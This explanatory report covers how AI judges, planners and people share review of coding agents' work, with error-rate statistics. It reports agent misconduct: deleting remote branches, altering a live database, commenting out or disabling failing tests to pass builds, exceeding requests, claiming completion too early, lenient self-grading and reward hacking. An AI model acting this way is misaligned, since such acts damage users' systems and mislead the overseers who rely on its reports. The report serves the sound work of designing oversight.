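# Triage of AI agent outputs: how review is divided between AI judges, planners and people

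## What layered review is and why it is used

In layered review, an AI model checks an AI agent's work first, and a person checks only part of it. This is most common in software, where agents produce more changes than teams can read, but versions of it exist for permission checks, mathematics and computer security.

Suppose a team's coding agent, a language-model program that edits files and runs commands on its own, finishes forty changes overnight, and one engineer has an hour to review them in the morning. If she reads them all, she has ninety seconds for each. Nuro, a self-driving company, similarly runs research agents overnight and has finished changes waiting for review by morning, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its own coding agent.

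The agent that wrote the forty changes is the worker. Before it began, a planner, usually another AI agent, split a broad goal into tasks and defined what would count as finished for each. A judge, also an AI model, then accepts, rejects or escalates each result. Escalating a result means sending it to a more expensive or more authoritative reviewer, in this case the engineer.

One model can do several of these jobs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that shares its underlying model with Codex, the coding agent whose work it checks. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the jobs are still kept separate because training pushes the worker to finish the task, so it tends to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle.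 A separate call to the model with one narrow question is also easier to test and improve.

A judge can filter cases or adjudicate them. Filtering means removing or passing cases in bulk so that fewer need close review. Adjudication means making the final decision on a case that is disputed, uncertain or important. A judge may be good enough to filter but far from good enough to adjudicate, because a filter can make many mistakes in one direction as long as a later reviewer catches them, while no one checks an adjudicator's decisions.

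Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which only 3 of 10,000 actions reached the user. Of the 10,000, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking. The judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, and the other three went to the user. Most of the filtering came from the sandbox boundary, which is a fixed rule, and the judge never sees what happens inside it.

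### What gets reviewed, and when

A reviewer can look at a plan before work starts, at an action before it runs or at a finished output. The engineer could have read the planner's list of forty tasks the evening before. That takes a few minutes, and removing a misconceived task at that point takes almost no effort. People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests for permission to act. This doesn't show that people review plans better, because plans may be wrong more often than requests to run a routine command. The agent also may not follow the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and they count this among the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

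Review can prevent some mistakes only if it happens before the action runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are shared lines of development, and another attempted to change the structure of a live database. An engineer who reads the finished work the next morning cannot prevent such mistakes. Software engineers usually review work as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it is merged into the main code. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that review at this point is useful when merging is the consequential step. It is too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or a command has exposed a secret.

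The finished output still needs review, because a long series of harmless actions can produce code that does the wrong thing, and nobody can see that until the code exists.

Designers also have to choose whether work waits for the reviewer's verdict. Claude Code uses both approaches when one agent delegates a task to another. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories, here allowed or blocked) can block the delegation before the second agent starts. When that agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything the agent did and at most attaches a warning. Blocking delays good work along with bad, so it makes most sense before steps that are hard to undo. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without this check because people can review those edits later in the version control history.

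An audit sample is a random set of cases that a person checks, whatever the judge decided. The check comes too late to prevent bad work in those cases, but it lets a team find bad work that the judge accepted before that work causes trouble.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Suppose that ten of the forty changes are bad, and that the judge sorts them as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
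|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Bad changes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The false accept rate is the share of bad changes that the judge lets through, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false reject rate is the share of good changes that it blocks, here 3 of 30, or 10%. The base rate is the share of changes that were good before review, here 30 of 40, or 75%. In reviews of actions, the base rate usually means the share that is harmful. Pass precision is the share of accepted changes that are good, here 27 of 29, or about 93%. It changes with the base rate even if the judge's two error rates stay the same.

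Coverage is the share of cases that the judge decides without a person. It depends on both routing and verdicts. If the team merges whatever the judge accepts and the engineer reads whatever it rejects, coverage is 29 of 40, or 72.5%. She has more than five minutes for each of eleven changes instead of ninety seconds for each of forty, but two bad changes are merged without her seeing them. If the rejected changes went straight back to the worker, coverage would be 100% with the same table.

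Most writers report false positives and false negatives rather than false accepts and false rejects, and the meaning of those terms depends on what the writer counts as a positive. Anthropic counts a block as a positive, so its "false negative" is a dangerous action let through (a false accept) and its "false positive" is a harmless action blocked (a false reject). Someone testing a checker of mathematical proofs could reasonably do the opposite and count "this proof is correct" as the positive, which would make a false positive a bad proof that passed. Comparing figures from two sources therefore requires knowing what each counts as a positive.

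Claude Code's judge had a false reject rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. Its false accept rate was 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, so each case moves that rate by about two percentage points. The judge works in two stages, a fast filter that tends to block and then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone had a false reject rate of 8.5% and a false accept rate of 6.6%, so the second stage removed nearly all of the needless blocks but let through more of the dangerous actions.

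OpenAI reports its judge's recall, the share of bad actions that the judge denied. Recall was 90.3% on cases of overstepping, so the false accept rate was 9.7%. That rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because those cases were synthetic. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the judge approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This implies a false reject rate of 0.9% only if the users were right to approve, and the same researchers warn that users approve commands they do not fully understand.

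"Precision" is also easy to misread. In code review it normally means the share of the reviewer's complaints that are justified. In the table that would be 8 of 11, or 73%, while pass precision is 93%. The complaint figure matters because somebody has to check each complaint. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a correct finding against the human time needed to verify it and the expected damage from a false alarm. They gave up some recall to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers stop using a noisy reviewer.

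### Judges that read and judges that investigate

An AI judge can be a model that reads the text of a change and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts judges like this, which work from fixed material, with judges that carry out their own checks and use the results. An investigating judge might run the tests, open other files in the project, query a database or look up a source. Several models that each repeat the same overall score do not count as an investigating judge.

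The argument for investigating is that whether a patch works depends on what happens when it runs, which may not appear in the packet. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could access the whole repository (all of the project's code) and run the code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff (the list of changed lines). OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the direction of the result is what one would expect.

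The broader evidence is less favourable to agentic judges. A survey by You and colleagues compared five of them with three models that reason without such checks, and found no uniform advantage. On RM-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, one agentic judge scored 83.7%, against 73.9% for the best ordinary model. The other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three ordinary models. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best ordinary model scored a point higher than the best agentic judge. Both tests give the judge two finished texts, so there is often little further evidence to find, and the survey acknowledges that they only partly capture evidence-seeking. The results are therefore a reason to skip investigation where the text already settles the matter, but much weaker evidence on whether to investigate when judging patches.

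Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. Anthropic hides the worker's explanations and tool results from the judge so that the worker can't talk it into a bad decision. Putting them back made the judge worse at catching overstepping. This fits with OpenAI's finding about repository access if what matters is where the evidence comes from. Repository access lets the judge check for itself, while the worker's commentary is the worker's account of its own conduct.

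Shi and DiFranzo focus on whether the checker is independent of the worker. A checker that shares the worker's model, context and evidence can share its blind spots, and a worker that runs the repository's tests and interprets the failures is still checking itself. They suggest protected tests, a separate security review, or a person who reads the diff itself rather than the agent's summary. They audited 63 public papers and documents on agent systems, and only four clearly showed that the checker was independent of the worker, though the systems may have more independent checks than the documents disclose.

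### Scarce reviewers and missing responsibility

The main reason for layering review is that reviewers are short of time. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to a figure from the code-hosting site GitHub cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents by vendors, maintainers and other practitioners, and the most common problem, raised in 35 of them, was that reviewers could not keep up.

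*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI and did so after ten months. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. The rate at which the company had to revert changes stayed flat. The study can't show whether the lighter review did little harm or reverts are a poor measure of what careful review used to catch.

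In open-source projects, people also seem to review less of the work done with AI. In the AI research repositories that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers, about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. For people who operate fleets of agents, the share was below 30%. In the sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no outside review or comment. Treude and Baltes caution that some review may now be invisible, because a developer who checks a change in a conversation with an agent leaves no trace on the pull request.

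When people cannot read everything, an AI judge is appealing partly because finding a fault can take much less computation than writing the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the worker's computing budget. However, the test included only bugs that people had already found, and performance fell off faster on model-written code, the kind this report is about.

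The case against layered review is that it can leave no one responsible for a decision. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a condition in which a decision goes ahead although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Suppose that company policy requires the engineer to sign off on all forty changes, but she can properly understand only ten of them in an hour. The AI judge has examined all forty but has no authority to approve any. If the engineer signs anyway, the record looks the same whether or not she understood the change.

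They argue that more automated checks can make this worse. A reviewer under pressure reads the green ticks instead of the code because it takes less effort, and over time she loses the familiarity with the code that she needs to judge it. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that teams could start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. Planners add to the difficulty because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, the interaction between agents that plan, execute and evaluate can obscure critical information before any person sees an output.

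Romanchuk and Bondar offer a theoretical argument without data. The approvals without comment that He and colleagues observed look like what it predicts, but the flat revert rate gives no sign of the damage one might fear. The argument also rests on the assumption that a person must approve every decision individually and that nobody owns the batch. A team can drop that assumption, as Romanchuk and Bondar recommend. Instead of signing for forty changes she has not read, the engineer would then answer for the arrangement as a whole, including what the judge may accept without her and how many of its acceptances she checks.

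## Deciding what the planner, the judge and the person each control

An engineer can answer for a system of AI workers and judges only if someone has settled which of them decides what. Anthropic, Cursor and Spotify have each described a system that runs coding agents with little supervision, and they divided the decisions differently. Cursor and Spotify later removed the judges they had started with. All three accounts come from the companies' own engineers, and none reports a controlled test of what the judge contributed.

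### Anthropic: a judge that uses the application

Anthropic built a system of three agents that writes whole applications over several hours. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The worker (Anthropic's "generator") builds the application. The judge (its "evaluator") clicks through the running application as a user would and tests the database behind it.

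The planner described the product and the broad technical design but left out implementation details. The engineer who built the system wanted this because a wrong technical detail in the specification would carry through into everything built on it. A broad specification is hard to test against, so before each stretch of work the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One of these agreements, for the level editor in a game-making application, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then scored the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its minimum, the evaluator sent the work back with an explanation.

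Anthropic gave the same short request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full system. The single agent's application looked finished, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a working game at more than 20 times the cost. This was only one comparison, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

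When a stronger model became available, the engineer moved the evaluator's check to the end of the run. The evaluator still found gaps, such as a record button in a music-production application that switched on and off but recorded nothing. On tasks the new model already did reliably, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense.

### Why agents grade their own work too kindly

Anthropic separated the evaluator from the generator because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. This was most obvious in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

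*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across ten models. The models rated code and actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation that had produced them. The follow-up ratings were more favourable, especially for bad work. In one setting, a follow-up made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. A patch that passed its tests outscored one that failed them about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, 92% when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

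The model's bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. A team can therefore avoid much of this bias by having the work reviewed in a new conversation, even by the same model. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not establish what causes the bias.

Self-checking is still useful for finding errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line. When an agent's own check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The 52% is low partly because only about a third of all the solutions were correct, as the other averages imply. A worker's report that its work is broken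 is therefore much stronger evidence than its report that the work is fine.

A separate judge can be lenient too. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real faults, decided they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. To calibrate it for visual design, an engineer gave it examples with detailed scores that matched the engineer's own preferences. For working applications, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds of this, the evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly. Even so, Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

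### Cursor: planners, workers and a judge that Cursor removed

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once to build a web browser from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin reports that Cursor first gave its agents equal status and let them choose tasks through a shared file. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could hand part of the project to subplanners. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project needed another round. Unlike Anthropic's judge, it did not inspect individual changes.

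Cursor later removed this judge because the agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well, according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*. For a time, one lead agent planned, delegated, reviewed, merged and decided when the work was finished. It had too many jobs and, among other problems, claimed completion too early. In the design Cursor settled on, each worker sends the planner that requested the work a written handoff, which includes the worker's concerns and any departures from the task. The planner then decides whether more work is needed, which the judge used to decide.

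Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that handled quality control and merged the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to pass their work through it, and it became a bottleneck. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor dropped the integrator.

Requiring every commit (a saved change to the code) to be fully correct caused a similar problem. A single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors. Lin suggests a final pass on a separate "green" branch, where an agent fixes the remaining errors before release. Accepting some errors was reasonable for a research browser that Cursor never meant outsiders to use. It would be a bad policy for changes that go live immediately, because the errors would reach users before the final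 pass.

Cursor brought review back in a different form in the system that Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which built a version of the SQLite database from its manual. Some reviewers saw a worker's full transcript, some saw only its output and others saw only the codebase. Lin found that no single type caught everything, but that different types complemented each other. Lin suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot to the quality of the result, though Cursor had also changed many other things that could explain it. Cursor's experience is a good argument against sending all work through a single checkpoint, but it isn't an argument against reviewing the work.

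### Spotify: fixed checks first, then a judge

Spotify uses a coding agent called Honk to make similar changes across thousands of software components. Its engineers worried most about changes that passed the automated tests but did the wrong thing, because these are hard to spot among thousands. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes two layers of defence. First, fixed checks format, build and test the code, and if any of them fails, no pull request opens. A judge then compares the diff with the original request. Spotify added the judge because some agents rewrote code or disabled unreliable tests without being asked.

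Over thousands of sessions, Spotify's judge vetoed about a quarter. The agent corrected its course in about half of those cases, so roughly one session in eight had a veto that the agent did not resolve. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had gone beyond the request. Spotify had not yet tested the judge on cases with known answers, so these figures don't show how often its decisions were right, and a change the judge accepted on the second attempt could still have been wrong.

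Spotify has since removed this judge as well. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), which reports a talk by two Spotify engineers, explains that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. As models improved, verification steps in the worker's own instructions proved sufficient. Spotify still doesn't let the worker decide whether its changes are accepted, so this may not conflict with the evidence on self-grading. Builds and tests run on a separate system, a pull request opens only after they pass, and people still review pull requests. Human review is now the bottleneck, as Honk's output has grown from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in ten days.

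### An order of checks for finished work

The three systems together suggest that finished work should go through deterministic tests first, then a judge, then a person. A deterministic test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code.

Tests go first because they take little compute and a worker's arguments can't change their results. They also keep code that doesn't build from reaching the judge and the person. The worker shouldn't be able to alter the tests that count, though. Spotify's early agents commented out failing tests and switched to an older version of Java to make builds pass. It also seems wise not to tell the judge that the tests passed. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), separate verifiers blocked most submissions that gamed the tests, but most verifiers let more of them through when shown the passing result.

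The judge should check what is hard to write as a test, such as whether the worker stayed within the request or whether a feature does more than appear on the screen. A team can skip the judge where the worker is already reliable, and should skip it where the judge can't perceive what matters. For example, Anthropic's evaluator could not hear the music its application produced, so a person had to listen.

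People should decide four things:

- **Intent.** Often only the person who made a request knows what it meant. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, found that agents misread what the developer wanted more than twice as often as they misdiagnosed the technical situation. One example was an agent that built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. The planner can settle intent when a request has only one sensible reading, such as an upgrade to a named version of a library.
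- **Priorities.** Cursor told its agents to implement the web's technical standards, and they spent their effort on obscure features that few sites use. A person has to say what matters more. Planners can still order tasks by which ones depend on others.
- **Significance.** Whether a correct result is worth releasing or acting on depends on what the organisation is trying to do. A judge can remove duplicates and obviously trivial results before a person looks.
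- **Irreversible steps.** A later reviewer can't repair these. The same analysis of coding sessions records agents that changed cloud infrastructure without permission and put user data at risk. No person needs to be involved if a fixed rule simply forbids the step.

Some finished work doesn't need a person's review. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million merged maintenance changes, most of them with no person involved. Many of these were simple changes made by fixed scripts, so they are weak evidence for merging an agent's more complicated work without review.

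The person is the last to review finished work, but needs to settle intent and priorities before the work starts and approve any irreversible step just before it runs.

### Acceptance criteria and wrong plans

The person who wants the work should decide what counts as success. The planner can turn that into detailed criteria, and the judge can flag any that are too vague to test. The worker may suggest criteria, as Anthropic's generator did, but should not make the final decision on the standard for its own work.

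Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a product built along these lines. The user writes a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, and a grader in a separate context applies it to the worker's output. Users without a rubric can give the model a good example and ask what makes it good. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, a guide to the same feature, claims that people could have written down most of their review feedback before the agent started. If so, writing criteria is a better use of a reviewer's time than sending work back.

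Criteria can also distort the work. When Anthropic's design criteria included the phrase "museum quality", the designs began to look alike. Lin warns that agents given a list of specific things to do tend to neglect anything else. Lin also found that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" work better than reminders to finish.

The more serious problem is a wrong plan. Suppose the planner wrote "endless scrolling" into the specification for the developer who wanted separate pages. If the worker builds it exactly as specified, a judge that sees only the specification is right to approve it, and a second judge with the same specification will approve it too. In mathematics, a correct proof of a misread problem can pass in the same way.

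Cursor ran into this problem with the first version of its browser, whose architecture could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the initial specification. On a smaller scale, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a controller that gave several agents the wrong starting version of the code.

The judge should see the original request as well as the plan, and assess separately whether the plan serves the request and whether the work follows the plan. Spotify's judge compared changes directly with the original request. Plain facts, such as which version of the code an agent started from, need only a fixed check that doesn't rely on what the agent reports.

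For long or expensive work, a person should also approve the plan before anyone builds on it. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes a product that proposes a plan and waits for approval before carrying it out, because a slightly wrong assumption early on can grow into a completely wrong solution. These checks don't help if the request itself is wrong. A person is most likely to discover that by looking at early results, while it is still easy to change direction.

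### When the planner and the judge disagree

A workable rule is that the planner, the judge and the person may each stop a piece of work, but only the one that set a requirement may relax it. The judge can reject work that the planner considers finished, and the planner can't respond by dropping the criterion the work failed. The judge can't excuse a failed test, even if there is good reason to think the test is wrong, and has to refer the problem to the person responsible for the tests. The planner can ask for more work after the judge has accepted a task, because that doesn't relax any requirement.

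The subject of a dispute should determine where it goes. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes sending a changed prerequisite back to planning and an execution error back to execution. If the judge finds a button that does nothing, the worker should fix it. If the judge finds that the plan contradicts the request, more attempts by the worker won't help, and the planner has to change the plan. Similarly, when the rubric and the task description contradict each other, Anthropic's grader gives a separate verdict, "failed", which ends the run without asking for another revision.

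If the planner defends its plan, the person decides, because the dispute is then about what the request meant. The agents can settle purely technical disputes themselves. In Cursor's SQLite project, one agent reconciled contradictory design decisions that different planners had made, and a neutral agent resolved conflicting edits to the same file.

The number of attempts also needs a limit. Anthropic's grader allows three rounds by default and 20 at most. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors they detected, and agents recovered from Spotify's vetoes at a similar rate, so many tasks will fail more than once. When a task reaches the limit, the person should receive the request, the disputed criterion and the judge's reason rather than the full transcript.

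The person can overrule the judge or the planner but should record why. Each reversal means either the verdict or the criterion was wrong, and someone should correct the error before the next run.

Letting every layer stop work causes delays, and delays led Cursor to drop its integrator. A stop should therefore hold up only the disputed task while unrelated work continues. These rules are inferences from the three systems, and none of the companies tested them against alternatives.

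Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel their own orders until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The planner writes "until payment clears" instead, and the worker builds that. All the tests pass, but the judge has the owner's request, sees that the plan contradicts it and stops the task. The planner corrects the plan and the worker tries again. The table sets out the roles for this project, with invented limits.

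| Layer | Inputs | Powers | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, before work starts | Customer complaints, shop policy, the planner's draft plan | Sets the goal, priorities and main criteria; approves or rejects the plan | Stops when the plan matches the policy and each main criterion is testable |
| Planner | Owner's request and criteria, current code, workers' handoffs | Splits the work into tasks; adds detailed criteria; can't relax the owner's | Stops when every task has passed, or asks the owner if a change of plan would alter the policy |
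| Worker | One task, its criteria, a private copy of the code | Edits that copy; can't edit the protected tests or issue real refunds | Submits when its own checks find no error; stops after three rejected attempts |
| Fixed checks | Submitted code, protected tests | Block any change that fails; only the engineer responsible for the tests can waive one | Stop after one complete run per submission |
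| Judge | Owner's request, plan, criteria, diff, a running test copy of the shop | Accepts the task, returns it to the worker, or sends a faulty plan to the planner | Gives one verdict per submission; escalates after the third rejection |
| Owner, before release | Working test version, unresolved disputes, plan for undoing the release | Settles disputes; approves the release and the first real refunds | Releases only when no dispute about policy or refunds remains open |

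## Measuring the judge before and after launch

In the online shop, the judge can accept a task without the owner seeing it. The owner needs to know the judge's false accept and false reject rates before relying on its verdicts. Measuring these rates requires a set of cases with known answers, and producing those answers is most of the work.

### Building a labelled test set

The cases should come from real work, because invented ones tend to be cleaner than what workers submit. A team could draw 300 submissions at random from the past month and save exactly what the judge would see for each. At least two people then label every case good or bad without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict, because people who can see the verdict drift towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used an AI judge to check recommendations against a catalogue,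 lists the visible verdict as a flaw in its labelling form.

The two people will sometimes disagree, and the team should count the disagreements before settling them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built judges for AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not written the standards labelled each item, and a senior expert decided where they differed. The team rewrote any standard that kept causing disagreement. If informed people still disagreed, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single final label hides real ambiguity. A team that uses its judge for triage could keep a third label, "unclear", and check that the judge escalates those cases.

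Settling every small difference between raters takes a lot of work when the labels are scores. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two critical care clinicians rated the output of two emergency triage tools on a six-point scale. The study averaged their scores unless they differed by three points or more, which happened in only 21 of 1,040 ratings. Accept-or-reject verdicts can't be averaged, so every disagreement about them needs a decision.

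The team should then split the cases into two parts, one for improving the judge's instructions and the other, the held-out set, for the final measurement. For one of its judges, Forum AI used about 230 items to improve the instructions and about 150 for the final measurement. If an engineer reads the judge's mistakes on the held-out set and then rewrites the instructions, the next score on that set will be too high, because the instructions have been adjusted to those cases.

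The team estimates the two error rates separately. To estimate the false accept rate, it needs enough bad cases, which are usually scarce. If one submission in ten is bad, 300 random submissions contain about 30 bad ones. Forum AI oversampled rare categories, and a software team can do the same by including changes it later had to revert. Taking the extra bad cases from the judge's own rejections would make its false accept rate look too low, because the judge has already caught those cases.

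### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose people label 200 changes and the judge reviews the same ones, with these invented results.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Bad changes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The judge agrees with human reviewers on 182 of 200 changes, or 91%. But a judge that accepted everything would score 90%. This one accepts 14 of the 20 bad changes, a false accept rate of 70%.

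A judge can look accurate because most of the answers it reviews are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have done almost as well.

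Chance-corrected statistics compare the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. For Cohen's kappa, luck means that each rater hands out the same number of each label as before, but at random. The people call 90% of the changes good and the judge accepts 95%, so they would agree on "good" in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. They would agree on "bad" in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Expected agreement is therefore 86%, and

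kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.36.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that reviewed the engineer's forty overnight changes agreed with the true labels less often, 87.5% of the time, but its kappa was 0.68. A quarter of those changes were bad, and the judge caught most of the bad ones.

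Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all the raters' pooled labels. In the table, observed disagreement is 9% and expected disagreement is 13.9%, so alpha is 0.35. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales, so it is convenient for checking how well people agree with each other before checking the judge. Forum AI required an alpha of at least 0.67 between its experts. The experts' alpha on whether a news source was state-controlled was 0.93 on the first set of items but 0.69 on the held-out set (95% interval 0.52 to 0.83). State-controlled sources were rare in the held-out set, so a few disagreements changed alpha a lot.

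Neither statistic can replace the two error rates. Kappa falls when bad work becomes rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, and it doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false accept rate minus the false reject rate, is a better single number. It doesn't depend on how common bad work is, and it is 0 for any judge that accepts good and bad work equally often. The judge in the table has a J of about 0.28.

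### How uncertain the error rates are

A judge that misses 20 of 100 bad outputs has an estimated false accept rate of 20%. Another hundred bad outputs could easily have given 15% or 26%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: if a team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates. With an observed rate p from n cases, it runs from

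[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root, where z is 1.96 for 95%. For 20 misses in 100, that gives about 13% to 29%. The simpler textbook interval breaks down when a judge makes no mistakes, because it runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval doesn't.

Here n is the number of bad cases, so going from 30 bad cases to 100 matters far more than adding good ones. By the same formula, Claude Code's false accept rate of 17%, measured on 52 cases, has an interval of about 9% to 30%. Thirty bad cases are too few to show that a judge misses fewer than 10% of bad outputs, because even if it catches all 30, the interval still reaches 11%.

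### Estimating how much of the work is good

The judge's pass rate is not the share of work that is good, because the judge passes some bad work and rejects some good work. If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards. The accepted outputs consist of the good ones that the judge didn't wrongly reject and the bad ones that it wrongly accepted:

pass rate = share good × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − share good) × false accept rate

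Solving for the share good gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

share good = (pass rate − false accept rate) / (1 − false reject rate − false accept rate)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of outputs, with a false accept rate of 30% and a false reject rate of 10%. The share of outputs that are good is then (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.60, or about 67%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 667 would be good and 333 bad. The judge would pass about 600 of the good ones and 100 of the bad ones, which matches the 70% pass rate.

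*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and uses the same two error rates in its main example. At those rates, the raw pass rate is higher than the true share of good work when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. In the paper's simulations, confidence intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true share, except when it was near 75%.

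Lee and colleagues also give an interval for the corrected pass rate. It combines the uncertainty in the measured pass rate with the uncertainty in both error rates, then divides by J, so the interval is very wide when the judge is poor at telling good outputs from bad. Suppose the 70% pass rate comes from 1,000 outputs and the error rates come from 100 bad and 100 good labelled cases. The interval is then about 57% to 77%. Running the judge on a million outputs would narrow it only to about 59% to 76%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. When they applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

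That is a lot of uncertainty for 200 labels. If people instead labelled 200 random outputs and found 134 good, the Wilson interval would be narrower, at 60% to 73%. Choi and colleagues found that the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model, and in none on a second test that included images. Their comparison favoured the judges because it left out the work of finding enough bad cases to measure the false accept rate. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges beat direct labelling on Chatbot Arena, although one did on an easier benchmark.

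The correction is still useful to a team that needs the judge's two error rates anyway, because the team can apply them to each new batch without labelling again. The share of good work can change from batch to batch, as long as the error rates stay the same. The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's pass rate and adds the average gap between people's labels and the judge's verdicts on a labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that this method goes wrong if the share of good work differs between that sample and the new batch. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a refined version held up better when the judge was poor at separating good work from bad. The choice depends mostly on whether the team has fresh labels from the batch it wants to measure. If it does, prediction-powered inference is safer.

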